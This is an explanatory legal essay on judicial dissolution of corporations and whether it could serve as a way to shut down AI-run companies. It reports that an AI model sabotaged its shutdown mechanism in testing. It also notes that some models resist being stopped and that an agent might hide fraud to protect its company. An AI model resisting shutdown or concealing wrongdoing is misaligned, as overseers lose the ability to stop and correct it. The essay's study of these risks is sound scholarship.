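# The corporate death penalty as a precedent for shutting down AI entities

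## How courts end a corporation in English and US law

"Corporate death penalty" is the informal name for judicial dissolution, a court order that ends a company's legal existence because of something the company has done. Courts in England and the United States have had some version of this power for centuries. Writers on AI law have borrowed it as a model in asking whether the state can end an AI system, or a company run by AI systems, that does serious harm.

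How the state can end an entity depends partly on what kind of entity it is. A corporation is a corporate person, which means it has legal rights and duties only because the law created it. Humans are natural persons, currently the only ones, and the law recognises their personhood rather than creating it. An AI system on its own is currently neither kind of person. An AI-run company, meaning a legal entity whose decisions are made by AI systems, is a corporate person like any other, regardless of who owns it.

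A corporation is created by a charter, a grant from the state that also sets the corporation's powers. In early America a charter was a statute that a legislature passed for one named company. Hall (2026), a law student who argues for reviving charter revocation in *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright*, writes that there were only about 300 American corporations by 1800. During the nineteenth century the states moved to general incorporation, under which anyone can form a corporation by filing the right papers. The modern charter, usually called articles of incorporation or a certificate of formation, has the same legal function as the early statutes.

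The word "shutdown" is ambiguous here because it covers at least three acts. Deregistration removes an AI agent or AI-run company from an official register, so that it can no longer lawfully transact, though the software may keep running. Suspension stops an AI system but keeps its state and its model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, so that someone can restart it. Deletion destroys every copy of the weights and state that anyone can reach, but others may remain because weights can be copied like any other file. Dissolving a company is closest to deregistration.

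### England: from the king's writ to the companies register

The American remedy descends from the English proceeding of quo warranto (Latin for "by what warrant"), which requires a defendant to show its authority for holding an office, power or charter. In the thirteenth century the defendants were often lords who ran private courts and kept the profits, and from 1278 Edward I sent judges around the kingdom to ask them for proof of their rights. Some judges demanded a written charter, while others accepted a plea that the right was older than anyone's memory. The lords resisted, and under the compromise in the Statute of Quo Warranto of 1290, rights that people had exercised peacefully since 1189 were valid. Hall presents the campaign as an attempt to abolish these privileges, but the compromise fits better with the historian Hilda Johnstone's view that Edward wanted to define them.

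The original writ was slow, and a judgment on it bound even the Crown. Lawyers came to prefer a quicker complaint, the "information in the nature of quo warranto", which began as a criminal charge and gradually became a civil one. *Quo Warranto in Missouri*, a 1972 law review note, traces this change and adds that from 1710 a statute let the Crown's lawyer file at the request of a private person, with the court's permission. American states adopted this later version.

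The City of London is the most famous English corporation to lose its corporate status in court. Charles II's lawyers accused it of levying unlawful market tolls and of publishing a petition that attacked the king for suspending Parliament. In 1683 the Court of King's Bench held that the City had forfeited its liberty of being a corporation, which passed into the king's hands. London's streets and markets stayed as they were, but the legal right to govern them changed hands, and the king now chose the City's officers. The Crown used the same threat to remodel some forty parliamentary boroughs. James II gave London its charter back in 1688, when his own throne was in danger. Parliament reversed the judgment in 1690, about seven years after it was made, by an act officially dated 1689.

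Parliament abolished quo warranto in England in 1938, and injunctions replaced it in disputes about public offices. Other procedures were already used to end companies, and these are now of two very different kinds.

English courts can wind up a company in the public interest. Winding up means collecting a company's assets, paying its creditors and giving what is left to its owners. Under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986, a government minister, the Secretary of State, can ask a court to do this when official investigations suggest that it is expedient in the public interest, even if the company is solvent. The judge has to find it "just and equitable" to make the order, and in urgent cases can put a provisional liquidator in charge before the full hearing. After the order, an official takes control from the directors and carries out the winding up. The company still exists in law until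 it is dissolved, normally three months after the registrar records that the winding up is complete.

The other route is striking off, which involves no judge. Under the Companies Act 2006, the registrar at Companies House writes to a company that seems to have stopped operating, publishes a notice if nobody gives a satisfactory answer, and then removes the company from the register. Directors can also apply to have their company removed. Since 2024, the registrar has been able to strike off a company whose founders used false information to register it. Any property still in the company's name passes to the Crown.

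Striking off is also reversible. A former director or shareholder can ask the registrar to restore a company that the registrar struck off for inactivity, and creditors and others can ask a court, usually within six years. Someone with a personal injury claim can apply later. The law then treats the company as if it had never been struck off, so a contract or lawsuit can resume.

Companies House removes several hundred thousand companies in an ordinary year from a register of more than five million, and most of them are dormant, abandoned or closed by their own directors. Public-interest winding up ends dozens of companies in some years and perhaps a couple of hundred in others. English courts therefore do end companies as a punishment for harmful conduct, but far fewer than Companies House removes through a clerical process with the same legal result.

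### How a US case runs

American states kept quo warranto, mostly by writing it into statutes. Ohio's current law, which Hall reproduces, allows the state to sue a corporation that has broken a law governing its creation or renewal, lost its privileges by failing to use them, or done something amounting to a surrender of its rights. The state can also sue over a forbidden corporate name that an official approved by mistake. The most important ground for harmful conduct is misuse, which applies when a corporation has abused a privilege the law gave it or exercised one "in contravention of law".

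Misuse does not require wrongful intent. In 1901 the Ohio Supreme Court took away a savings company's right to do business because it had issued illegal certificates, and held that where the misuse amounts to a public abuse "the writ must issue regardless of intent". This makes the remedy easier to apply to software, where intent is hard to prove and arguably hard to define.

The plaintiff is nearly always the state attorney general. In Missouri, as *Quo Warranto in Missouri* sets out, a county prosecutor can also sue, but only over matters that specially affect the county. A private person needs a special interest in the dispute, the court's permission and the government lawyer's approval, which is entirely discretionary. Wisconsin lets a private person sue when the attorney general refuses, but in most states an attorney general who is not interested can leave the company alone.

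The case begins with a written complaint that names the corporation and the specific acts for which it should lose its charter. The court then orders the company to appear and answer, and the company responds with its defences and the facts that support its right to exist. If the state files directly in Missouri's supreme court, the judges can appoint a commissioner to find the facts, but they can reject the findings. The proceeding is civil, and the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Standard Oil v. Missouri* (1912) that the state can bring a separate criminal prosecution over the same facts.

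If the state wins, the usual judgment is ouster. Full ouster takes away the corporation's charter, while partial ouster takes away only some of its powers and leaves it in business. Missouri judges have considerable discretion. They can impose a fine where they find an improper motive, or order ouster only if the company fails to pay, and they are reluctant to grant ouster unless it serves a public purpose. In one case, a debt-collection company that had been practising law without a licence kept its charter on condition that it stopped. Ohio has been stricter on at least one point. In 1988 its supreme court heard a case about a corporation whose founding papers had three signatures, two of them forged. The court held that once the state had proved such a violation of the law under which a company was created, judges had no discretion to refuse dissolution.

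After full ouster, the court appoints a trustee or receiver to wind up the company. This person takes control of the property under the court's supervision. The assets, which would include any AI system the company owned, go to creditors first and owners last.

### Five cases

The opinion that later judges and campaigners quote most comes from a case about the sugar industry. In 1887 the owners of a group of refineries handed their companies' shares to a board of eleven men in exchange for certificates. The board picked the directors, collected the earnings and could mortgage the refineries. One of the companies, the North River Sugar Refining Company, stopped refining. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve it. At the trial in 1889 Judge Barrett had to decide whether these were acts of the corporation and, if so, whether they were grounds for forfeiture. The state's code allowed forfeiture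 for abusing powers or exercising privileges the law had not granted. The state won, and the New York Court of Appeals decided the company's last appeal in the state courts, *People v. North River Sugar Ref. Co*, on 24 June 1890.

Judge Finch wrote for a unanimous court, "The State, which created, asks us to destroy," and he thought so severe a penalty needed serious grounds. The state had to prove that the company had exceeded or abused its powers and that this harmed or threatened the public. A private quarrel between shareholders or a technical slip was not enough.

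The company's best defence was that the corporation, as an abstract legal entity, had done nothing. It argued that its shareholders had joined the combination, and that they were legally distinct from the company. The facts weakened this defence. In April 1887 the shareholders had voted unanimously to join, and in September the company's secretary signed the agreement. In November they passed a resolution claiming that they had never really agreed, and three weeks later they sold every share, for $325,000, to a man who passed the shares on to the board. Finch also rejected the argument in principle. He wrote that the legal entity was a fiction and that the state had really given the charter to "the acting and living men" behind it. In his view, the corporation had acted when all of them acted together, and the state would be taking the charter from them if it revoked it.

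This reasoning depends on there being people behind the company, and an AI-run company may have none. A similar problem arose in an older Tennessee case mentioned in the notes printed with the opinion. The legislature had incorporated a school for young ladies without naming or providing for anyone to run it. The court held the charter invalid because a corporation could not exercise its rights without natural persons.

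The court found that the company had harmed the public by surrendering its independence to a huge partnership that owed the state nothing and escaped its supervision. It declined to rule on monopoly as such, and affirmed the company's dissolution. The refiners then reorganised in New Jersey, which since 1889 had allowed one corporation to own shares in another. They incorporated there as the American Sugar Refining Company in January 1891, about seven months after the New York ruling. According to Econlib's *Refined Sugar and the Sugar Trust*, this single company remained the most prominent in the industry.

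Ohio's margarine case shows why a court might prefer dissolution to a fine. Ohio banned yellow colouring in margarine in 1890 and all colouring in 1894, according to Court News Ohio's *Dairy Production in Ohio*. The state accused the Capital City Dairy Company of colouring its margarine to look like butter, selling it without proper labels and refusing to cooperate with inspectors. The company offered no evidence. It argued that the laws were unconstitutional, that the proper remedy for breaking them was criminal prosecution, and that making margarine was not a privilege granted by the state.

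Spear (1900), in *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Capital City Dairy Co*, rejected all of these arguments. The laws regulated margarine and did not forbid it, and the company's own charter described its business as a "right, privilege and franchise". A small fine from a prosecution would not deter a rich company with a large business, given how much cheaper margarine was to make than butter, and the state's food commissioner had found convictions hard to get. The judges also considered what the company had done after the lawsuit began, as evidence of its attitude. They called its conduct "persistent, defiant and flagrant", and in a single order they ousted the company and appointed trustees to wind up its business. The company took the case to the US Supreme Court, which found no merit in its complaint about interstate commerce (text on Justia).

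The same Ohio court stopped short of the full penalty in 1936. Buhl Optical was a Delaware company that practised optometry in Ohio, where the law reserved the profession for licensed individuals. The state wanted the company ousted from Ohio entirely. The court ousted it only from optometry and left it free to do anything else an optical company may lawfully do, as Hall reports. Full ouster would have excluded Buhl from Ohio but would not have dissolved it, because Delaware had issued its charter.

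Puerto Rico used the remedy against a company that owned too much land. Congress had limited agricultural corporations on the island to 500 acres each, and Rubert Hermanos, a sugar company organised in 1927, had the limit written into its articles. When the attorney general sued in 1937, the company admitted that it held some 12,188 acres. The attorney general did not have to show that the extra land had hurt a particular person. In July 1938 the island's supreme court cancelled the company's articles, ordered its immediate dissolution and winding up, and fined it $3,000 (*Puerto Rico v. Rubert Hermanos, Inc*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1942).

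The government asked for a receiver on the day of the judgment, but appeals held up the request. Nearly four years later, in March 1942, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Puerto Rico on whether the local court could appoint one. The receiver, a court-appointed manager, was to preserve the enterprise "as a going concern" until a final settlement, even though the court had ordered the corporation dissolved.

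The modern example is Backpage, whose classified-advertising website repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Its companies were limited liability companies, a newer form than the corporation, and Delaware has a parallel statute for cancelling their certificates of formation. In November 2018 a Delaware judge cancelled the certificates, holding that companies which had abandoned the responsibilities of their status "must be forever denied the rights and privileges" attached to it (quoted in H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty*, 2024, an entry in an open online casebook). Federal agents had already seized the website in April of that year, so the cancellation ended the legal existence of companies whose business had been offline for seven months.

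### How often it happens

A 1995 survey by the lawyer Thomas Linzey, cited by Hall, found statutes for revoking corporate charters in 49 states and the District of Columbia. H2O calls revocation a rare remedy in practice, for crimes that are "severe and continual". Backpage largely fits that description, but older courts were less consistent. An Illinois medical school lost its charter in 1899 for selling degrees at $25 each, without any finding of a crime. A Nashville baseball club lost its charter at trial for repeatedly playing on Sundays, but Tennessee's supreme court restored it in 1912 because it considered the offence too minor.

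There seems to be no national tally of charters revoked for wrongdoing, so claims about frequency are uncertain. Salon's *Bring back the corporate death penalty*, a commentary from August 2026, says it has happened only a few times since the nineteenth century, usually over severe environmental destruction. Both claims look wrong, since Hall alone collects more cases than that, and they concern matters such as gambling, fraud, unbuilt railways and margarine. Most of Hall's examples are old, though. In Oregon, Hall found only one case in which the state sought to revoke a charter for corporate wrongdoing. It was against another optical company, and in 1947 the court banned the unlawful practice instead of dissolving the company.

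American states, like Companies House, routinely dissolve companies that stop paying their fees or filing their reports. Many can apply for reinstatement once they catch up on the paperwork.

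## The view that dissolution already gives the state an off-switch

Several prominent figures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, have warned that giving AI systems rights would make dangerous ones harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that AI-run companies pose no such problem. They argue that the state may dissolve corporate persons because it creates them, and that this power is an off-switch "already in place". They make this claim only for corporate persons. Most of their paper concerns AI systems that might one day count as natural persons, which a state could not end so freely.

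A legal off-switch is appealing partly because it works from outside the machine. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. An agent cannot disable a dissolution order by editing a file on its computer. The order takes away what the agent holds through the law, such as a bank account, contracts and property. Whether this stops the agent depends on how much it needs those things.

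### How an A-corp would work

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Its premise is that AI agents are hard to tell apart. One "agent" may be a swarm of copies working with models from several firms, and half of them may no longer exist by the time anyone complains. The A-corp avoids this problem because the law would deal with the company rather than with any particular piece of software.

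One or more humans would form the A-corp and put their names on a public register. A sale of the company would take effect only once it appeared on the register. The A-corp would have a unique number, much like a driving licence, and could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could reach their other assets in cases such as using the company to hide a fraud.

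An AI "manager" would then receive the company's private key, a secret number that lets its holder sign messages in a way that others can check but not forge. An act is legally the company's if and only if it is signed with the key. The manager can also issue tokens that carry narrower powers. In the paper's example, an AI agent improving a home internet connection makes seventeen copies of itself. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A bank or supplier can check the signature against the register in a fraction of a second, without needing to know how many agents there are or whether it dealt with the same one yesterday. If a copy misuses its token, the company cannot plead that the copy exceeded its instructions, because the copy is not legally a separate agent.

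The company's assets pay for the computing power that the agents run on. Arbel and colleagues argue that every agent needs resources whatever its goal, and that computing power is the one resource it can never do without. This lets the law influence software that may feel no fear or pain. A fine leaves the agents with less to spend on their goals, so a competent manager will avoid fines and be careful about which other AI systems get tokens. An A-corp that chooses badly will run out of money and stop without a court having to intervene.

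If someone turns off one copy of an AI but its A-corp survives, the A-corp keeps its property and contracts, and other copies can carry on. The paper calls a court's dissolution of the A-corp "genuine shutdown", even if some weights remain on a server. It compares leftover weights to DNA in a test tube, which does nothing until somebody supplies the means to grow it. An escaped copy without an A-corp would be "effectively unbanked", and a cloud provider that sold it computing power would have no enforceable contract.

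They admit that this does not fully define shutdown, since individual copies might care about their own survival and resist being turned off. But they claim it is precise. Philosophers disagree about when an AI agent has ceased to exist, but anyone can look up whether a company has been dissolved. Researchers could therefore test whether an agent tries to prevent its company's dissolution.

I think the resource argument is sound, but dissolution is not enough by itself. An agent without assets is harmless only if nobody gives it any and it cannot take any.

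Today a court could dissolve an AI-run company, and the software could keep running while a stranger paid for its cloud account. Arbel and colleagues recognize this gap but do not expect market pressure to close it, because money launderers prefer anonymous partners and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. They want a law requiring agents to register before taking significant actions and businesses to check the registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused.

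### Registers that everyone checks

Two other proposals rely even more on this refusal to deal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with agents that have no owner to sue, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Its proposal is modeled on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. Since an AI agent has no hull, the court would seize its registration, meaning its right to operate in the economy.

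An agent that broke the rules would lose its registration, and other agents would have to refuse to serve it or risk sanctions themselves. The companies that supply the underlying AI models would also check a list of sanctioned agents. The paper calls the excluded agents "digital outlaws", after the medieval practice of withdrawing legal protection from offenders. It acknowledges that some outlaws would carry on in the informal economy. It also predicts that sanctioned agents would clone themselves under new credentials, so it suggests barring a sanctioned operator from creating new agents, or allowing new ones only on probation.

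*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which ties every registered agent to an identified person or company. The agent carries credentials that expire, and software at both ends of a transaction checks them before the agent acts. A breach of contract, an order from an authority or unauthorised copying can trigger revocation. Revocation cancels every credential derived from the original, so the agent's sub-agents also lose their authority. The agent may still be running, but every participating organisation refuses it. If a full stop would cause serious losses, the system can narrow the agent's powers instead.

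This scheme also addresses the liability that can continue after an agent's authority is revoked. Under ordinary agency law, a person who deals with an agent in good faith, without knowing that its authority has ended, can still hold its principal to the bargain. An agent that trades with thousands of parties could run up large debts before all of them learned of the revocation. Its architecture sends the revocation to each party's software and records how long the agent kept acting after its authority ended.

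Blycha and colleagues say that how much their scheme reduces harm depends on the share of agents registered, and that it would not stop an agent from breaking into other people's devices for computing power. The company Nooriam developed the scheme's protocols and is their current steward, so it has an interest in compulsory registration.

All three schemes are proposals, and no register of this kind seems to exist. Blycha and colleagues found no digital identity system in force that covers AI agents, though Estonia is testing identity codes for them. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but an entry identifies the system and its provider without controlling what the system does. The closest existing rules are in company law. Reyes, a law professor, describes a 2021 Wyoming law that lets "algorithmically managed" businesses form limited liability companies, and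 a similar Tennessee law from 2022. Most of the organisations these laws were meant for run on simple, passive programs. The ordinary company register already covers any AI-run company that takes an ordinary legal form.

### Whether the state can dissolve a company at will

Alexander and Simon contrast natural persons with corporations, whose shutdown they call "a simple exercise of state discretion". A footnote in their paper quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who writes more carefully that corporations "can be dissolved at will (with an appropriate process)". The need for an appropriate process matters a great deal in American law.

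In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature rewrote Dartmouth College's 1769 charter to bring the college under state control. The trustees objected, and in 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The ruling could have put existing companies largely beyond the reach of legislatures, but Justice Story pointed out in a separate opinion that, when granting a charter, a state could reserve the power to change or revoke it. States then wrote this power into charters, incorporation laws and constitutions. Hall also links the decision to the spread of quo warranto statutes.

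The reserved power is broad. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1881), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a street railway's charter, but the company's property still belonged to its shareholders and creditors. A legislature therefore has something close to the discretion that Alexander and Simon describe, while an attorney general has to persuade a court.

In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group with a New York charter, alleging that its executives had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit. Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022, before trial. He reasoned that the allegations, even if true, mostly described harm to the association, its members and its donors, not the kind of public harm that justifies a corporate death penalty. He also noted that narrower remedies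 were available and that dissolution could affect the members' freedom of speech and assembly. The rest of the case went ahead, and in 2024 a jury found the association's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable for more than $4 million.

By this standard, an AI-run company that cheated only its owners would probably survive, while one that repeatedly defrauded the public might not. Repeated fraud would be easier to prove against an A-corp. The North River company could argue that its shareholders had acted, not the company, but an A-corp's signature would be on every transaction. These signatures could also count against dissolution, because if they traced the harm to one token, a judge might well ask why cancelling that token was not enough.

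### Political misuse

Texas shows how little an attorney general may need to start a case. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, tried to close Annunciation House, a Catholic network of migrant shelters in El Paso, alleging that it smuggled and harboured migrants. A local judge blocked him, but in May 2025 the Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling and let him bring the case, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Paxton dropped it in November 2026, after nearly three years, according to El Paso Matters' *AG Ken Paxton drops Annunciation House lawsuit* (2026).

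The state dropped other suits in the same month. It dismissed its action to terminate the charter of FIEL Houston, a group that serves immigrant families (MALDEF, 2026, *TEXAS DROPS LAWSUIT SEEKING TO SHUT DOWN HOUSTON NONPROFIT*). It also gave up an attempt to ban the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil-rights group, from Texas. The attorney general's office had abandoned several other lawsuits since the Democrats swept the midterm elections (Nguyen, 2026, *Ken Paxton drops lawsuit seeking to ban CAIR from Texas*). Another dropped suit, against the Latino voting group Jolt Initiative, had followed a Fox News host's unsubstantiated comments about illegal voter registration (Serrano, 2026, *Lawsuit against Latino voting group Jolt Initiative dropped*). The incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, plans to review all of Paxton's lawsuits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues,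 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*).

Paxton's office may have had legal reasons for dropping these cases, but the timing suggests the election mattered. The problem occurs in both parties. James, a Democrat, called the National Rifle Association a terrorist organisation while running for office, although Cohen later rejected the NRA's claim that the lawsuit was political retaliation.

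These groups had time to contest revocation before it took effect, a protection that a deregistered AI agent would lack. Annunciation House still had its charter when its case ended. Under a register that every bank and supplier checks automatically, revocation could take effect within seconds, and any hearing might come afterwards. That speed makes such a register a better off-switch than a quo warranto suit, but also easier to abuse, because an official who disliked an AI-run news service could put it out of business without winning a case.

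Holders of this view can reasonably reply by giving up the word "discretion" and keeping the off-switch. A corporation has no claim to exist for its own sake, so a court has to weigh only the interests of the people it affects. Legislatures could also use their reserved power to set the grounds in advance. Hall notes that antitrust statutes in many states still allow charter revocation, and an AI statute could do the same for specified harms. It could also copy the clerical route. An AI-run company that missed a required safety audit would lose its registration, as companies now do for failing to file reports, and could get it back by passing the audit. That would leave less to an attorney general's choice and would not require proof of harm.

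Emergencies are harder because a state may need to act before it has proved its case. English courts already appoint provisional liquidators to companies before a full hearing, and a judge could similarly freeze an A-corp's keys for a few days. The choice of registrar also matters in emergencies. Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent of AI developers and the businesses that use their agents, but would allow a government to run it. After the Texas cases, independence from elected prosecutors looks at least as important.

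## The view that ending the company misses the machine

Sceptics of the corporate model raise three objections. The program can keep running after the company is dissolved, whoever is behind the company can form another, and the threat of dissolution may not influence an AI. Many would prefer the law to act on the people responsible for an AI system, or on the system itself.

### What winding up does to the software

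A hypothetical company has $250,000 in the bank and a model whose weights would sell for $150,000, for total assets of $400,000. It owes a total of $300,000 to the people it harmed and other creditors. A court dissolves the company and appoints a receiver, who sells the weights, pays the creditors in full and returns the remaining $100,000 (ignoring fees) to the owner.

The receiver can easily cut off the AI's spending by taking over the company's bank account. The company rents its computing power from a cloud provider, and if the receiver cancels that contract, the servers and the software running on them stop. But the receiver may keep paying for a while, since a working business often sells for more than its parts.

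The model's weights are harder to deal with. The bank account alone would leave the creditors $50,000 short, so the receiver has to sell the model to pay the victims in full, and the buyer can then start it up again. If the court ordered the receiver to delete the weights instead, the creditors, including the victims, would get about 83 cents on the dollar and the owner would get nothing.

A company that licensed its model from a developer would have no weights to sell. Its licence would normally end, but the developer would keep the weights and could still license them to others. If the weights were free to download, ending the licence would make little practical difference. The receiver controls only the company's property, so most copies held elsewhere would be out of reach. They may belong to someone else, or nobody may know they exist.

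Defenders of dissolution can reply with the A-corp's resource argument, that a copy without money or contracts can do little. This argument is good for a stray copy but weak for weights that the receiver has sold, because the buyer will supply the money. A court could require the buyer to retrain the model or pass a safety test before using it. That would lower the sale price, so lawmakers who wanted both full compensation and a safe sale would probably have to make AI-run companies carry insurance.

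### Coming back under another charter

The sugar refiners took about seven months to reorganize in New Jersey, but software could set up a new entity much faster. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports that a new legal entity can cost as little as $70 and that Delaware will form one within an hour for $1,000.

LoPucki, a law professor, is concerned with companies that no human controls. Another law professor, Shawn Bayern, had worked out how to create them under existing American law. A person sets up two limited liability companies whose operating agreements put the same kind of software in control, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. The law has rules for companies that lose all their members, but each of these still has the other as a member.

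LoPucki argues that competition between states makes companies controlled by algorithms very hard to stop. American states earn fees by selling charters, and founders can buy one from any state, wherever they plan to do business. The chartering state's law governs who may control the company and what it must disclose, and only that state's courts can dissolve it. A company that expects trouble can form a second company in another state, transfer its assets there and dissolve itself, without moving its operations. If one state banned algorithmic control, most founders would go elsewhere and the state would lose their fees. LoPucki expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

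A program can also control companies in several places at once, and revoking one charter has no effect on the others. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program with a company in each would keep one on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one company surviving would be about 65%. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, adds the possibility of a "suicidal corporation", which another company creates to commit a wrong and then cease to exist, so dissolving it would only complete the plan.

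Dissolution deters a company much less if it can move its assets elsewhere first. Suppose an AI-run company can gain 100 from a fraud and has an 80% chance of being caught and dissolved. If dissolution costs it 150 in assets and contracts, the expected loss is 0.8 × 150 = 120, and the fraud isn't worth committing. But suppose the company has already moved everything valuable to a sister company, and would lose only the 20 it costs to get a new charter and start again. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the fraud pays. Better detection would not help, because even certain dissolution would cost only 20.

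To deter this fraud at the same rate of detection, the total loss has to exceed 125. If the state ends the charter and recovers the gain of 100, the expected loss is 0.8 × 120 = 96, slightly less than the gain. The state would also need to add a fine of more than 5.

LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any assets a company has in its territory, no matter who chartered it, and can make obedience a condition of doing business there. LoPucki says governments have mostly chosen not to use these powers over foreign companies and have deferred to the law of the chartering state. So the problem is partly political will. Banning sanctioned operators would also help, but officials can't enforce a ban without knowing who is behind the new company.

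In the United States that has become harder again. LoPucki described a bill that would have made companies report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, and cited an estimate that gave an earlier version a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass such a law in 2021, but the government has since exempted American companies from it. The exemption became permanent in August 2026, and the Treasury will delete the information that US persons already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered in the United States must still report (Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*). In Britain, by contrast, Companies House has required new directors to verify their identity since November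 2025.

### Punishing something that may not care

The deterrence calculation assumes that somebody compares the gain with the loss. Lemley and Casey (2019) argue in *Remedies for Robots* that a robot will do this only if its algorithm counts legal sanctions as a loss. Similarly, Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agents built on language models do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment would deter them. Developers could try to give them these values, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt also points out that agents often do harm because they are bad at a task, which a penalty would not fix.

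But a corporation has no feelings either, and the law deters it through the people who own and run it. This can also work for an AI-run company with a human owner, as long as the owner has something to lose and some control over the AI. If there is no such owner, then by the resource argument the agent itself has a reason to protect the company, which pays for its computing power. Palisade's shutdown tests suggest that some models will resist being stopped even though nobody told them to value survival. However, an agent that wanted to save its company wouldn't necessarily obey the law, since it might get better at hiding fraud instead of stopping it.

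Destroying a dangerous program can prevent further harm even if the threat of destruction doesn't deter it. Lemley and Casey call this the "robot death penalty". They mean destroying all of the underlying code, because punishing one robot makes little sense if others are running the same program. They would consider it where a robot is causing unjustified harm that nobody can stop, either because its workings aren't understood or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. Courts already order the killing of pets that repeatedly attack others.

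Even so, Lemley and Casey think the penalty should be rare. A self-learning system may have useful abilities that are inseparable from its harmful ones, and it may be better to go back to an earlier version that behaved well. Thousands of other people might also have bought robots that run the same code, and courts generally can't take property from someone who is not a party to the case. A manufacturer could disable all of those robots with a software update, but Lemley and Casey think a court that ordered this would probably be going too far.

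*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) goes a step further and considers criminal punishment. It starts with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that got $100 in bitcoin every week to buy things online for an art exhibition. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The people responsible were easy to find in that case, but Abbott and Sarch focus more on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault.

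They argue that convicting an AI of such a crime would be coherent, because the law already convicts corporations for harm that comes from defective procedures and is hard to blame on any individual. Conviction might also provide general deterrence and publicly condemn the conduct. They still conclude that it isn't justified, because it would require radical legal changes, could hurt innocent people connected with the AI, and might lead to further claims for AI rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same thing with fewer drawbacks.

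Shutting down an AI might satisfy a victim's desire for revenge, which punishing a human instead is less likely to do. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) argues that someone injured by a self-driving car may be angry with the car itself, and that compensation from the manufacturer might not satisfy them. However, a psychological study that Mulligan cites found revenge satisfying when the offender recognised why they were suffering, which a deleted program can't do.

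The evidence on what the public wants is thin. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the research but reports no new experiment. The most relevant studies it covers are by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, whose participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them. Most participants were unwilling to grant an AI the assets or independence that Lima's team considered necessary for punishment. They also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and saw it only as a way to reform the system. In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own money so that a computer program that had cheated them would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

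Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if legal punishment fails to give victims what they expect. They note that people may not see deletion as harmful, whether or not it wrongs the AI. Dissolving a company while its software keeps running seems even less likely to satisfy victims than deleting the software.

### Acting on people and on the system

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, explains why many lawyers would rather hold people responsible. A corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to humans, but an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but the car's liability would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. Chesterman recommends traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harms. In the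 winding-up example, that security could cover the $50,000 the victims would lose if the court ordered the model deleted.

Regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first did so in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The company had to delete any algorithms derived even partly from the data (law firm Mintz, 2024). This remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement because it takes away what a company built with data it should not have had.

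The 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is a clear example. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos, and had to confirm the deletion under oath. The app had already closed in August 2020, but the company had renamed itself Paravision and was still operating after the order, according to the law firm Weil (2021). The order targeted particular models and the business survived, which is almost the reverse of a corporate death penalty.

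In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission. It also paid $1.5 million, and its weight-loss business carried on. In 2023 Amazon's Ring had to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed, according to an article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. CyberScoop describes a similar order proposed that year against an education technology company.

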